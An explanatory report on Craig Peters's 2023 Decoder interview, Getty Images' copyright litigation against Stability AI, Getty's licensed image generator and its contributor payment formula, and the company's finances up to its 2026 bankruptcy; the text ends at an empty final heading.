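# Nilay Patel's Decoder interview with Getty Images CEO Craig Peters on generative AI

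## The 2023 interview and what each man argued

On 27 September 2023 Nilay Patel, editor-in-chief of the technology news site The Verge, interviewed Craig Peters, chief executive of the picture agency Getty Images, before a live audience in California. They discussed generative AI, software that produces pictures, text or sound on request, and how it would affect photographers and the companies that sell their work. Patel released the recording on 5 October as *Getty Images CEO Craig Peters has a plan to defend photography* (Patel, 2023), a 34-minute episode of his podcast, Decoder, and The Verge published a transcript.

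Patel interviewed Peters at the Code Conference, an invitation-only technology and business event held every year by Vox Media, The Verge's parent company. Patel was one of three journalists who had just taken over from Kara Swisher as hosts (Event Marketer, 2023). Peters came on directly after Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, and replied to Scott in several of his answers.

Patel worked briefly as a copyright lawyer before becoming a journalist. Peters joined Getty in 2007 and became chief executive in 2019, according to The Verge's *Kevin Scott, Craig Peters, and David Baszucki join Code 2023* (2023). Getty licenses pictures to newspapers, advertising agencies and corporations, and passes a share of each fee to the contributor who made the picture. Its editorial collection covers real events in news, sport and entertainment, while its creative collection holds staged stock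 pictures for advertisements and brochures. Getty now works with more than 600,000 creators and holds over 662 million images and videos, according to Schrader's *Getty Images files for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware* (2026).

In September 2022, a year before the interview, Getty banned contributors from uploading or selling AI-generated pictures, citing worries about copyright. Soon afterwards, in The Verge's *Getty Images CEO says firms racing to sell AI art*, Peters criticised companies for rushing such tools to market. He also announced a partnership with the Israeli firm Bria on AI editing tools, so the ban was not a rejection of the technology as such. In early 2023 Getty sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, and on 25 September, two days before the interview, it launched its own generator. Peters told Fortune (2023) that the new tool "wasn't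 trained on the open internet with stolen imagery."

### Image generators, copyright and fair use

An image generator is an AI model that produces a picture from a written description. It learns from training data, a very large set of pictures with captions. In the most common method, a program covers one of these pictures with random specks and has the model predict which specks to remove, using the caption as a guide. The program then adjusts the model weights, the numbers that determine what the model produces, so that the next prediction is slightly better. After enough rounds, the model can start with only random specks and remove them step by step to produce a picture that fits a user's description. Traces of the training pictures can appear in the output, even though the weights don't store those pictures as files. Stable Diffusion, for example, sometimes put Getty's watermark on its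 output.

Copyright gives the maker of an original work, such as a photograph, control over copying it, adapting it and distributing it. It protects the particular expression and leaves ideas, facts and general styles free for anyone to use. Training normally involves making copies, because a developer has to download the pictures first. In the United States such copying may still be lawful without permission if it counts as fair use, which courts decide case by case by weighing four factors:

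- The purpose and character of the use: commercial copying weighs against the copier, and a new purpose or meaning weighs in favour.
- The nature of the original: imaginative works get stronger protection than factual ones.
- The amount taken: copying a whole work, or its most important part, is harder to justify.
- The effect on the market: copying that replaces sales or licences of the original counts against the copier.

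Many AI developers say that training is fair use. Peters rejected a common argument for this, which he attributed to Scott, that a model learning from pictures is like a person reading *Moby-Dick*. He replied that computers aren't human, and that the companies that own them are making money, often by aiming at markets that already exist. Those last two points bear on the first and fourth fair use factors.

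He also brought up "the Warhol case", and Patel said this was why the conference had played Prince before Scott's session. The Supreme Court had ruled four months earlier on a portrait of Prince that Andy Warhol made from a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. Warhol's foundation had licensed the portrait to a magazine, and the Court held that the first fair-use factor favoured Goldsmith because photographers license their pictures to magazines for much the same purpose. The decision helps Peters where an AI picture takes the place of a stock photograph. It applies less directly to training itself, because Warhol's portrait came from one recognisable photograph and most generated pictures resemble no single picture in the training data.

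Peters (2024) challenged the developers' position again that December in *Respecting fair use rules won't prevent AI from curing cancer*. Music Business Worldwide's *The CEO of Getty Images just delivered a public smackdown* described him as asking for a more nuanced approach than a blanket claim of fair use.

### Peters's four demands

Patel asked whether Getty's own photographers saw AI as a problem. Peters wouldn't put it that way because half a million people have differing opinions, but he said many of them worried that others were training models on their work and profiting from it. Peters made four demands in response to this and later questions.

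Peters wanted developers to be transparent about their training data, though he didn't say how detailed the disclosure should be. His other proposals depend on that transparency, because a photographer who can't find out that a developer used her pictures can't object or ask for payment.

Peters wanted owners to have the right to decide whether anyone trains on their work. He and the developers disagree most on this point. Fair use requires no permission, so if training is fair use, an owner's refusal has no legal force under copyright. Peters wanted training to be licensed, which means the developer asks first and usually pays.

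Peters wanted payment but named no rate. He ruled out "a de minimis check", meaning a token sum, arguing that the pictures are fundamental to the tools. Getty's formula for paying contributors, which he described on stage, sets how to divide the money but does little to determine the total.

Peters also wanted the makers of models to carry some liability for them, without the shelter of "something like Section 230". Under Section 230, part of a 1996 US law, an online service is not treated as the publisher of what other people post there, so someone defamed by a post can generally sue its writer but not the website. This rule fits image generators badly because the company's own model makes the picture, although a user requests it. In 2023 no court had settled whether Section 230 covered them. The law also makes an exception for intellectual property claims, so it would have been little use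 to a developer facing a copyright suit like Getty's. Peters's demand matters much more for other harms, such as a fake picture that ruins somebody's reputation.

Patel then asked whether Getty was having productive conversations with Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. Peters said they were talking, but he couldn't promise the talks would produce anything. He complained about a "PR bullshit layer" in which companies join an industry group to improve their reputation, point to their name on its website and change nothing. He didn't name the companies, which makes the charge hard to check.

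Patel then asked whether the industry would work out its own rules through private deals, as he said the music business had done because fair use rulings were so unpredictable. Peters hoped the industry would not need the courts. He thought some technology companies were willing to look for solutions, but others were doing as they pleased and "damn the consequences", so Getty was also spending millions of dollars on litigation.

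Getty has since made some of the agreements Peters hoped for. It announced a deal with OpenAI in June 2026 (Gould, 2026, *Why is the world's largest image library partnering with OpenAI?*), and it has another with the AI search company Perplexity. These deals cover the display of Getty's photographs inside the companies' products, which is a different permission from the one Peters sought in 2023. According to Getty's quarterly report, which Schrader cites, the company also earns revenue by giving customers access to its content to train AI models, which is closer to his demand. A market for licensed training therefore exists, but that doesn't mean developers have to buy from it.

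### Authentic photographs and content labels

Patel and Peters also discussed deepfakes, which are realistic fake pictures of people or events. Patel recalled Peters saying that marking real photographs as authentic would not be enough, and asked what other problem remained. Peters answered that generators can produce so many pictures, and people can spread them so fast, that authentic ones get "crowded out". When a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon spread in May 2023, he said, people called Getty's newsroom to ask whether it was real.

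He also said he had heard that AI had produced more images in the past year than people had taken with cameras. That is almost certainly wrong, because people were taking more than a trillion photographs a year, and estimates from that summer put the total number of AI images ever made at around 15 billion. His concern is still valid without the statistic, since one convincing fake at the right moment can do the damage.

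Patel asked about the Content Authenticity Initiative, a coalition Adobe founded in 2019 that promotes Content Credentials. These are records attached to a file that show where it came from and whether AI was used to make it. The initiative's piece *4,000 members* compares them to nutrition labels. Shutterstock, Getty's main rival, had joined the initiative two months before the interview. Peters said Getty was "in the discussion", but the company had not adopted them.

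He gave two reasons. The scheme put the work and expense on people who make real photographs, and he thought the companies behind generators and platforms should bear them instead. The label was also stored mostly in the metadata, the information kept in an image file alongside the picture, which anyone can remove. He gave the example of The Verge, Patel's publication and a Getty customer, which stripped the metadata from Getty's photographs as soon as it loaded them into its publishing system, because smaller files make pages load faster.

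The second reason was fair in 2023 but is weaker now. According to Adobe Research, invisible watermarks in the pixels can survive cropping, compression and screenshots, and fingerprinting can match a picture stripped of its metadata to its original record. In 2024 an Adobe scientist demonstrated Content Credentials that persisted after the metadata was gone. News publishers' habits are still enough of a concern that IPTC, the standards body for news metadata, now checks more than 500 publishers every month to see whether they keep the credits and captions in their photographs.

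His first reason is harder to assess. Labels on AI pictures would put the burden where he wanted it, but someone could use a generator that adds no label, so an unlabelled picture could still be AI-generated. A label on a real photograph at least gives an honest photographer some evidence that it is real. Labelling real photographs is also becoming less of a burden. In September 2026 Apple announced that the iPhone 18 Pro can sign a photograph at the moment of capture. Gregory (2026), who had argued for such cameras for more than a decade, welcomed the feature in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*. However, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Content Credentials*, guidance from January 2025, called the field "nascent and rapidly evolving".

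Getty has continued to argue that the duty to identify AI images belongs on the AI side. Its executive Grant Farhall said in iTnews' *Getty Images advocates for regulatory and industry action for AI-generated images* that without such an obligation, the public has to verify images itself. In Campaigns & Elections' *Getty Images’ Answer to AI Slop?*, an article that Getty sponsored, a Getty employee said that staff and automated checks establish where a picture came from, and that Getty's libraries still don't accept AI images. It isn't clear whether Getty has adopted Content Credentials for its photographs.

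### The photography trade and the reach of copyright

Patel's last big question was whether AI would repeat what the internet had done to photography. The internet had brought in more photographers and new ways to distribute pictures, prices had collapsed, and many professionals had lost their careers. Peters granted that AI meant a lot of change. He thought authentic pictures and useful tools would keep their value, and that Getty would thrive if AI led to more creators and struggle if it replaced them.

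Getty has since gone bankrupt, but that does little to answer the question. The company lost $206.1 million in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Getty Images to go private under 'prepackaged' bankruptcy* (2026), and filed for court protection on 21 October 2026. Peters was still chief executive. The bankruptcy plan hands ownership to the Getty family and the investment firm Koch Equity Development, and Getty promised in *The Getty Family and Koch Equity Development Commit to Equity Investment* (2026) that contributors would notice no difference. Getty blamed lawsuits by former holders of its warrants (rights to buy shares), a failed merger with Shutterstock, and heavy debt payments. That is the company's own account, but the figures Schrader reports fit it fairly well. Revenue in the second quarter of 2026 fell by only 2.5%, to $229.1 million, while interest came to $57.3 million, a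 quarter of revenue. Getty did acknowledge unspecified trends affecting its advertising customers and iStock, its cheaper stock brand, but called them manageable.

Andrew Sussman, an audience member, observed that patents and copyright rest on the same clause of the US Constitution, yet patent rights had narrowed while copyright had mostly expanded in length and scope. He asked where the creative expression is if someone converts a picture into a series of numbers, and whether Congress should consider if copyright has become too broad.

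The history of copyright supports his argument. The first federal statute, in 1790, protected maps, charts and books for 14 years, renewable once. Congress added photographs in 1865, and protection now generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years.

Peters replied that the US Copyright Office was taking submissions on AI and Getty would send one, that regulators tend to lag behind technology, and that copyright "needs to evolve". He finished by saying he didn't know whether that answered the question. It didn't, because Sussman had asked whether copyright should shrink, and "evolve" could mean either growing or shrinking. *The Code Conference 2023*, a live blog (Kastrenakes and Peters, 2023), obscured this by reporting that an audience member had asked whether copyright should adapt to AI and that Craig Peters agreed.

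Peters also didn't respond to the point about numbers, though he could have partly answered it. Every digital photograph is a series of numbers, and nobody thinks it loses its copyright for that reason, so the copies a developer downloads for training are ordinary copies. Model weights are a harder case because training derives those numbers from millions of pictures at once, and nobody can recover most of the pictures from them.

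## Getty's lawsuit against Stability AI

Patel suggested on stage that a Getty win against Stability AI might bring down the whole industry. Peters replied that the stakes were high and that Getty was spending millions of dollars on the litigation. Patel's worry was reasonable in 2023, because many other developers had also trained on pictures from the open web, and a ruling that Stability needed permission could have applied to them too. US law also normally lets a court award at least $750 in damages for each registered work that someone infringes, so infringing a million registered photographs could cost a developer $750 million.

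No court has yet decided whether Stability needed Getty's permission. Getty lost most of its UK case in November 2025 and has appealed, while its US case has only passed an early stage.

### What Getty alleged

Getty sent Stability a letter of claim on 16 January 2023. The UK judgment, the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), reports that Getty said Stability had scraped its content, which Getty put at 12 million links, and used it to train AI models without consent. Getty sued in Delaware on 3 February. Bloomberg Law's *Getty’s AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability’s Bid for Dismissal* (2026) reports that the US allegation covers more than 12 million photographs. Getty served its full UK claim on 12 May.

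According to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*, Getty's UK claim also accused Stability of copying the text and metadata attached to the pictures. Getty argued that its detailed captions made its pictures especially useful for training. Stability got its training data through LAION, an outside group that had published a list of more than five billion web links with accompanying text. The list held no pictures, so Stability had to download copies to train on them.

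Getty also complained about its watermark, a translucent grey banner with the Getty or iStock name that appears on every picture on its websites until a customer buys a licence. Stable Diffusion sometimes produced pictures with a garbled version of it. This is good evidence that Getty's pictures were in the training data, since the model could hardly have learned the banner anywhere else. It's much weaker evidence that a generated picture copies any particular photograph, because the same banner appears on millions of them.

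Stability admitted that it had used at least some of Getty's copyright works. The UK judge, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, made no finding on how many, so the figure of 12 million is still only Getty's claim.

### Why Getty dropped the training claim in the UK

The UK trial opened on 9 June 2025. Getty initially claimed that Stability had infringed copyright by copying the photographs for training, the claim most relevant to Patel's question. But UK copyright law covers copying done in the UK, and shortly before closing arguments Getty accepted that there was no evidence of training there. Stability had kept the pictures on Amazon's cloud computers and maintained that the training took place in the United States.

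Getty also dropped its claim that some generated pictures copied its photographs. Stability had blocked the prompts that produced the examples, so Getty had largely obtained what it wanted. Getty's claim under database right, which protects the investment in compiling a collection, depended on the other two claims, so Getty dropped it too.

Smith later formally dismissed these claims in the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025). She insisted that the wording show that Getty had fought for them up to closing arguments and then abandoned them, so that nobody in the UK or elsewhere could suggest the court had ruled on them. The case is therefore not a ruling that AI training is lawful in Britain. In a statement reported by SiliconANGLE (2025), Stability acknowledged that Getty's withdrawal had left "only a subset of claims before the court".

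### Secondary infringement

The main remaining copyright claim was secondary infringement, which Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal copyright aspects* describes as aimed at downstream dealings in infringing goods. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, a person commits it by importing an "article" into the UK, or distributing one in the course of business, without the copyright owner's permission. The article must be an "infringing copy", and the person must know or have reason to believe that it is. The Act covers articles made abroad if making them in the UK would have infringed copyright.

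If a foreign factory presses CDs of an album without permission and a dealer ships them to London, the dealer infringes UK copyright even though all the copying took place abroad, because pressing the discs in the UK would have been unlawful and each disc contains the album. A foreign company might instead copy thousands of albums without permission, have a computer work out statistical patterns in them, and send London only the resulting table of numbers, which contains none of the albums.

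Getty and Stability disagree about whether model weights, which are like that table, should count as an infringing copy. Parliament probably never considered this question when it passed the Act. Penningtons Law's *Copyright and AI* points out that the Act was written for a world of physical copies such as books and CDs. The comparison to a table has limits as a legal argument. Smith heard several analogies at the trial, found them "invariably controversial", and put them aside.

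On 4 November 2025, Smith agreed with Getty that a model can be an "article". Stability had argued that the word covers only physical objects, which would exclude anything sent over the internet. Smith noted that the Act's definition of copying includes storing a work electronically "in any medium". Courts generally read old statutes in light of new technology, and she thought Parliament's broad wording could cover cloud storage. Otherwise, copyright owners would lose this protection whenever people traded copies online.

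But Smith held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy. Both sides relied on Sony v Ball, a 2004 case about a memory chip that held a copy of a video game's data for a fraction of a second. The judge in that case had decided that the chip was an infringing copy, but only while it held the data. Getty argued that whether an article is an infringing copy depends on how someone makes it, since the chip didn't have to keep the copy. Smith took the case to mean that the article must contain a copy at some point, and Stable Diffusion's weights never had.

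Getty had conceded that the model stored none of its photographs. An expert witness compared file sizes to show why. One dataset used in the training took up about 220 terabytes, while the weights of an early version of Stable Diffusion fitted in a 3.44-gigabyte file, roughly 64,000 times smaller. A file that size could not store the whole collection, though it could store a few pictures. The experts agreed that a model can memorise individual images, mostly when the training data contains many duplicates, and can then produce nearly identical ones. Getty offered no evidence that this had happened to any of its works, and an owner who could prove it would have a stronger case.

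Getty's lawyers warned that developers could copy works abroad and then import the product. This is a serious objection to the result, but Smith answered that Parliament can't have meant to cover something that isn't a copy.

She also set out what would follow if she had misread the Act, and most of it favours Getty. UK users had downloaded Stable Diffusion many times, perhaps millions, and she would have treated those downloads as imports. Stability had distributed several versions through Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. It also knew that its training data included pictures used without consent. In a June 2022 internal chat that included the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, staff discussed removing watermarks from the data and predicted "a ton of noise" whether or not the training was legal.

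Stability also offered Stable Diffusion through a website, DreamStudio, which ran on servers outside the UK and never sent users the model. Getty accepted that this involved no import. Smith's finding that such a remote service could never amount to secondary infringement limits what Getty could gain.

### The watermark findings

Getty won part of its trade mark claim. UK law bars a business from using a sign like someone else's trade mark if customers are likely to think the two businesses are connected. Smith found that some watermarks from early versions of Stable Diffusion met this test. She rejected Stability's argument that its users were responsible for the pictures.

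Smith called her findings "both historic and extremely limited in scope", a phrase quoted in Decision Marketing's *Creative industry AI fightback sinks into 'murky waters'*. They rested on a few examples, including a picture of spaceships and one of a Japanese temple garden, and she couldn't tell how often ordinary users had produced anything similar. She found no infringement by two later versions of Stable Diffusion. By December 2025 Stability had retired all the infringing versions, and Smith refused the company permission to appeal on this point.

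Smith rejected Getty's further claim that the watermarks harmed its reputation or gave Stability an unfair advantage. Getty had shown that prompts such as "Obama, news photo" could produce distorted pictures with its name on them, and she accepted that this was a real concern for a company that sells authentic photographs. But Getty had no evidence of how often people used such prompts. She also thought most users would throw away a picture with a watermark, which makes it hard to see what Stability gained. Stability's staff had tried to filter watermarked pictures out of the training data for later versions.

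### The appeal

On 16 December 2025, Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on secondary infringement. She described the issue as a pure question of law on which "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ", and said no court had considered it before.

The Court of Appeal took up the case in the week of 9 November 2026. Getty was asking it to hold Stability liable for infringing its copyright in the UK, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. Popple and Acton (2026), writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, expected the appeal to centre on the meaning of "infringing copy", and probably of "article" too. It would not reopen whether Stable Diffusion stores copies. Getty therefore needs the judges to accept that unlawful copying while making a model is enough for the model to be an infringing copy. Stability could win if they decide that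 an infringing copy must contain a copy at some point or, contrary to Smith, that an article must be a physical object.

Getty has a textual argument, because the Act defines an infringing copy by whether "its making" infringed copyright. Stability's reading is still more natural, since it gives "copy" its ordinary meaning.

The BPI, the trade body for British record companies, intervened in the appeal, so it could put arguments to the court without being a party. The appeal matters to record companies because the same sections of the Act protect sound recordings, and developers, including Stability, train music generators in much the same way.

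No judgment appears to have been issued by early December 2026, and Hogan Lovells lists the appeal as pending. If Getty loses, a developer can train a model abroad and then distribute it in Britain without infringing copyright there, provided the model stores no copies. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons described this as a way to circumvent UK copyright. If Getty wins, developers who offer models for download in Britain would risk liability, but those who run their models on foreign servers would not, at least under this part of the law. Many of the best-known commercial generators run on foreign servers.

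### The US case

The American case is the one that could test the legality of training itself, but it has moved slowly. Getty litigated in Delaware for two and a half years before it withdrew the suit on 14 August 2025 and filed a new one the same day in the Northern District of California. Stability had admitted that the California court had jurisdiction over it, according to that court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026).

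The new complaint contains seven claims. Stability asked Judge Trina Thompson to dismiss all of them except copyright infringement. On 23 April 2026 she dismissed one of the six and let the other five continue. Bloomberg Law reported that she had also found the copyright claim sufficient, but she did not need to rule on it because Stability had not challenged it.

Thompson dismissed Getty's claim over false copyright information, in which Getty argued that the garbled watermark falsely labelled Stability's pictures as Getty's. The statute required Getty to show that Stability knew the label was false and intended it to encourage or hide infringement. Thompson accepted that Getty had adequately alleged the knowledge but not the intent, because Getty seemed to treat the watermarks in its complaint as an accidental by-product of training. She gave Getty until 7 May to amend the claim.

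Stability had also argued that one of the trade mark claims was really a copyright claim. Thompson disagreed because Getty was complaining that customers might think the two companies were connected, which is a different harm from copying. She also allowed claims that Stability had weakened a famous brand. These claims require Getty to be a household name, and Getty had cited more than 708,000 customers in a year and 2.8 billion annual searches on its website.

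The ruling gives little indication of who will win, because at this stage an American judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks only whether they could plausibly support a claim. Smith rejected comparable arguments about harm to Getty's reputation after hearing the evidence, and the evidence in California could lead to a similar result.

Getty said after the UK judgment that it would use Smith's findings of fact in the American case, Pinsent Masons reported. Her findings about what Stability's staff knew should help Getty, although the California court doesn't have to adopt them. Her finding that the model stores no photographs favours Stability, but it matters less in California, where Getty can sue over the copies Stability made for training. Stability can argue that this copying was fair use. Courts have ruled on that defence for other developers, but not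 yet for Stability.

### The cost and what the cases can settle

Peters's "millions" was accurate. *Getty granted appeal bid in UK AI images dispute but costs mount* (Hersey, 2025) reports that each side had spent more than £7 million on the UK case alone by 17 December 2025. The High Court regarded Stability as the overall winner up to that point, which is bad for Getty because the loser in an English case normally pays a large part of the winner's costs.

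Even so, that sum is small next to the interest Getty was paying on its debts before its bankruptcy. The cost matters more to photographers, hardly any of whom could afford such a case. If courts decide that developers need permission, most photographers will still depend on a company like Getty, or on a group lawsuit, to enforce that requirement.

Patel's question combined a legal issue with a prediction about the industry. The California case can settle whether Stability broke US copyright law by training on Getty's photographs, though a trial court's decision wouldn't bind courts in other cases. The UK appeal can settle only whether British law applies to a downloadable model trained abroad. Neither case can show that a Getty win would bring down the industry, which would depend on the size of the damages, whether judges ordered developers to withdraw their models, and whether those developers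 could afford to replace them with models trained on licensed pictures.

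## Getty's licensed image generator and how it pays photographers

Getty built its image generator, Generative AI by Getty Images, with the chipmaker Nvidia. Other developers had told Peters that they hadn't tried to get licensed training data because nobody could get enough of it. On stage, he told Patel that the tool was "a big bullshit on that statement" and presented it as proof that training on licensed data works.

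He was right about that, since Getty was still selling the generator in October 2026. It's much harder to tell whether photographers have done well from it.

### What Getty sells

Getty trained the first version only on its creative library of staged stock pictures. It left out its news photographs, partly to prevent deepfakes, according to London Freelance's *Getty gets ‘AI’ fever*. Customers could generate a picture from a typed description and use it anywhere, permanently. Getty promised not to add these pictures to its libraries for others to license.

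The main selling point was indemnification, Getty's promise to cover a customer's legal costs if a generated picture led to a claim. Peters said advertisers could get into trouble over a tattoo, the Empire State Building or even a particular smiley-faced firework. Getty originally offered this protection without a cap, but coverage now starts at $50,000 per image and only enterprise customers get it uncapped, according to Getty Images' *Generate new AI images or modify our creative imagery*. A $50,000 limit could fall well short in a serious case. In its own suit against Stability AI, Getty said it was entitled to up to $150,000 for each infringed work, Fortune reported.

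Indemnification also doesn't make the customer the owner of the picture. London Freelance noted that copyright probably doesn't protect the generator's output, so a rival might be free to copy an advertiser's generated picture.

The training data has also changed, and no longer comes only from Getty's contributors. In April 2025 AIwire (2025) put it at about 200 million images, all from Getty's creative library. In July 2026 Getty Images (2026) published a summary of the training data, as the European Union's AI Act requires. The current version of the generator, available in the EU since November 2025, depends on a model from Bria, the Israeli firm that Getty partnered with in 2022. Its training data contains 479 million images from Getty and Bria's other suppliers. Getty says that every image is still licensed and none was scraped.

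The summary provides some of the transparency that Peters demanded of other developers. However, it describes the collection as a whole, not individual pictures, so a photographer can't use it to check whether her work is included.

### Could it produce a real person?

Craig Peters said the tool didn't know what the Pope or Balenciaga was and couldn't combine them, alluding to a fake picture of Pope Francis in a designer coat that had spread that March. When Jay Peters, a reporter at The Verge, asked what Getty would do if the tool made an image of Joe Biden or Donald Trump, Craig Peters replied that it couldn't.

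Patel had tried the tool beforehand and showed the audience five of its pictures. He first asked for well-dressed people at the Code Conference in a Ritz-Carlton ballroom. The tool rejected the prompt until he removed the hotel's name, and he guessed that it had mistaken Ritz-Carlton for a person. He then asked for a famous pop star and a Super Bowl-winning tight end holding hands in a convertible, with Taylor Swift and Travis Kelce in mind. The first result showed two men, one of whom looked like the actor Zac Efron. The second showed a woman in football pads and a man in a slightly wrong jersey, and neither closely resembled Swift or Kelce.

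The Ritz-Carlton refusal probably came from a filter that checks the words of a prompt. Filters miss things, and Peters compared relying on them to "whack-a-mole". He relied mainly on the training data instead. A model learns from captions what a named person looks like, so if no caption mentions Taylor Swift, it can't link her name to her appearance. The convertible pictures fit this explanation because a model that had learned about Swift and Kelce might well have drawn them from that description.

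But a model can produce somebody's face even if it can't identify the person. Getty's generator makes new faces using what it learned from the many real ones in the company's creative library. Some of these will resemble a famous person by chance, which is probably how Efron appeared. A user could also describe a politician's hair, build and clothes, and keep generating images until one was close enough. Jay Peters asked whether somebody could engineer a prompt like this, and Craig Peters again said no, which was too strong a claim about faces, though reasonable about names.

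Five pictures are far too few to show how often this happens. The current training data excludes public figures, according to Getty's summary, and Bria removes names from it. This reduces the chance of a likeness but can't rule out a coincidental one. Getty's AI editing tools work only on creative pictures, so customers can't use them to alter a Getty news photograph of a president.

### The payment formula

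Patel asked Peters what formula Getty uses to share money from a generated picture with photographers. According to *How will Getty pay photographers* (2023), Getty had considered paying them each time the tool used their work to make a picture. That requires attribution, which means working out which training images contributed to a picture and by how much. Peters said Getty had tested several attribution tools and found none good enough.

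Getty bases contributors' pay on their share of the training set and how well their work has sold over time. Peters called this a proxy for quantity and quality. Creative Bloq reported similar terms, with a "pro rata share in respect of every file" and another share based on traditional licensing revenue. AIwire reported that the payments recur for as long as the tool earns money.

Getty doesn't appear to have published how much of the tool's revenue it shares or how it weights the two factors. If w is the weight on the number of images, the formula is roughly:

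Payment = pool × (w × share of images + (1 − w) × share of past licensing revenue)

As a hypothetical example, suppose the pool is $1 million and the two factors count equally. A photographer made 0.01% of the training images, and her work brought in 0.03% of past licensing revenue. She receives:

$1,000,000 × (0.5 × 0.0001 + 0.5 × 0.0003) = $200

In a library of 200 million images, 0.01% is 20,000 photographs, so she earns one cent per photograph. If none of them had ever sold, she would get $50. Her payment could range from $100 to $300 depending on the weights, but doubling the pool would double her payment under any weights.

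The formula favours established photographers with large portfolios and long sales records. If every file counts equally, it also rewards people who upload many similar pictures. A newcomer with ten photographs of a rare craft would get almost nothing, even if the model depended on them to depict that craft.

The formula also does not compensate photographers for lost sales. If an advertiser generates a picture instead of licensing a photographer's work, the photographer loses the usual royalty, which is 20% of the fee for most royalty-free creative stills, according to an undated Getty Images overview of the contributor agreement.

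The move to Bria's larger training set could reduce payments further. The same 20,000 photographs would make up about 0.004% of 479 million images. This wouldn't matter if Getty calculates shares only among its own contributors, but it isn't clear whether it does.

Attribution is easy, though, for most of the tool's use. In MarketBeat's *Getty Images Q2 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), Peters told investors that changes to existing photographs made up more than 70% of usage. According to Getty's product page, a customer must license the original before downloading a modified version, so Getty knows whose picture it is and can pay an ordinary royalty.

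Patel asked whether the tool would undercut hiring a photographer. Peters said it was too early to know, but that finding an existing photograph was often quicker than generating one, and the result more authentic. The usage figure fits his view, although customers may have preferred other companies' generators for making pictures from scratch.

### What contributors have received

Getty promised at launch to compensate contributors for any of their work in the training set. Alex (2024), a stock photographer based in Lisbon who blogs about the trade, complained in November 2024 that more than a year had passed and Getty still hadn't said when or how much it would pay. Adobe, Shutterstock and Pond5 were already paying him for AI training. A reader later replied that Getty had now paid, but "it is just pennies", and that contributors had to download a report and search it to find the amount.

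One reader's comment is weak evidence, but the payments are probably small. If Getty divided the hypothetical $1 million pool among all of its more than 600,000 creators, they would receive less than $2 each on average.

It is also unclear whether contributors can opt out. Creative Bloq couldn't tell at launch, and London Freelance pointed out that Getty's assurances depended on photographers having licensed their work for AI training. This matters because Peters wanted owners to decide whether their work was used for training. A photographer who signed a general agreement before image generators existed may have given Getty the legal right to use her pictures this way without really deciding to allow it.

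Adobe, which trains its Firefly models partly on pictures from its own stock library, offers no opt-out and says its existing terms permit training. It pays a yearly bonus at its own discretion. The September 2026 bonus depended on which of a contributor's files Adobe had considered for training over the previous year and how many licences it had sold for them in that time (Adobe, 2026). Counting only recent sales should help newcomers more than Getty's formula does. But Getty has promised a share of revenue, while Adobe won't say whether it will pay a bonus next year. Adobe also lowered its minimum payout from $25 to $1 for three months for people who received the bonus, which suggests that many of the payments were small.

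Shutterstock has run a contributor fund since 2022. PhotographyTalk puts Shutterstock's average payment for AI training at about $0.0078 per image. At that rate, a photographer would earn $156 for 20,000 images.

### Has attribution become practical?

The most direct way to measure a photograph's influence is to retrain the model without it and see how the output changes. Doing this for hundreds of millions of photographs would take too much computing power, so researchers estimate the effect mathematically or look for training images that resemble the output. The mathematical estimates have become much faster since 2023. Searching for similar images takes even less computing power, but it can credit a photograph that had little effect on the output. Both methods are difficult to verify on a commercial model because a proper check would require retraining it.

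Getty's current model depends on Bria, which considers attribution good enough to use and advertises a system that pays its data suppliers according to their influence on each generated picture. Peters said in 2023 that Getty would adopt a fairer method if it found one, but Getty doesn't appear to have announced any change to its payment formula.

Better attribution would probably have a larger effect on which photographers are paid than on how much they receive. A generated picture of an office meeting may draw slightly on millions of photographs, so even an exact division of the fee would give each photographer a tiny fraction of a cent. A photographer of a rare craft would gain the most, because the model could have learned to depict it from few other pictures.

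### Licensing pictures to AI companies

Getty also sells AI companies access to its collection. In the last quarter of 2025, it signed a multi-year agreement with a large, unnamed AI company covering its data and creative content, according to AllMind's *Q4 2025 Getty Images Holdings Inc Earnings Call*. Peters told investors that custom AI training sets were a new source of growth.

The June 2026 agreement with OpenAI only lets ChatGPT display Getty's photographs in search results, and Gould reports that it doesn't allow training. A user who wants to reproduce one of the photographs still needs a licence from Getty. The exact terms aren't public, and it isn't clear whether photographers earn anything when ChatGPT displays their pictures or only when somebody buys a licence.

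### Can licensed AI and photography both thrive?

For two years, Getty's revenue gave some support to Peters's hope that the company would thrive alongside AI. Getty Images (2026) reported revenue of $981.3 million for 2025, the highest in the company's history. The fourth quarter was especially strong, partly because Getty counted a good deal of revenue upfront from two new licensing agreements, including the one with the unnamed AI company.

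The next year was weaker. The table compares the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, using figures from MarketBeat's transcript, Getty Images' *Form 8-K* (2026) and Schrader.

| | Q2 2025 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Creative revenue | $130.8 million | $127.4 million |
| Editorial revenue | $88.3 million | $96.5 million |
| Other revenue | $15.7 million | $5.2 million |
| Annual subscribers (12 months to June) | 321,000 | 240,000 |
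| Interest expense | $36.6 million | $57.3 million |

"Other revenue" was unusually high in 2025 because of three new licensing agreements that included some AI rights. Its later decline was larger than the fall in Getty's total revenue. Creative and editorial revenue together grew by about 2%, helped by exchange rates.

Getty still lost a quarter of its annual subscribers, and it reported pressure on iStock and on sales to advertising agencies. Stout, in *Getty Images Chapter 11*, blames AI for eroding the low end of the market, where customers want generic pictures and aren't too fussy. That is plausible for iStock, but Getty attributed the weak agency sales to wider problems in advertising. Editorial is the part of the business least exposed to generators, because they can't photograph real events such as football matches, and its revenue rose by 9.2%.

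Getty can evidently make money from both human photography and AI. Its revenue figures don't show whether photographers are thriving, because they don't include what individual contributors earn. Getty's results also don't list the generator's revenue separately, so contributors can't tell how large the pool should be.

### Debt and the bankruptcy

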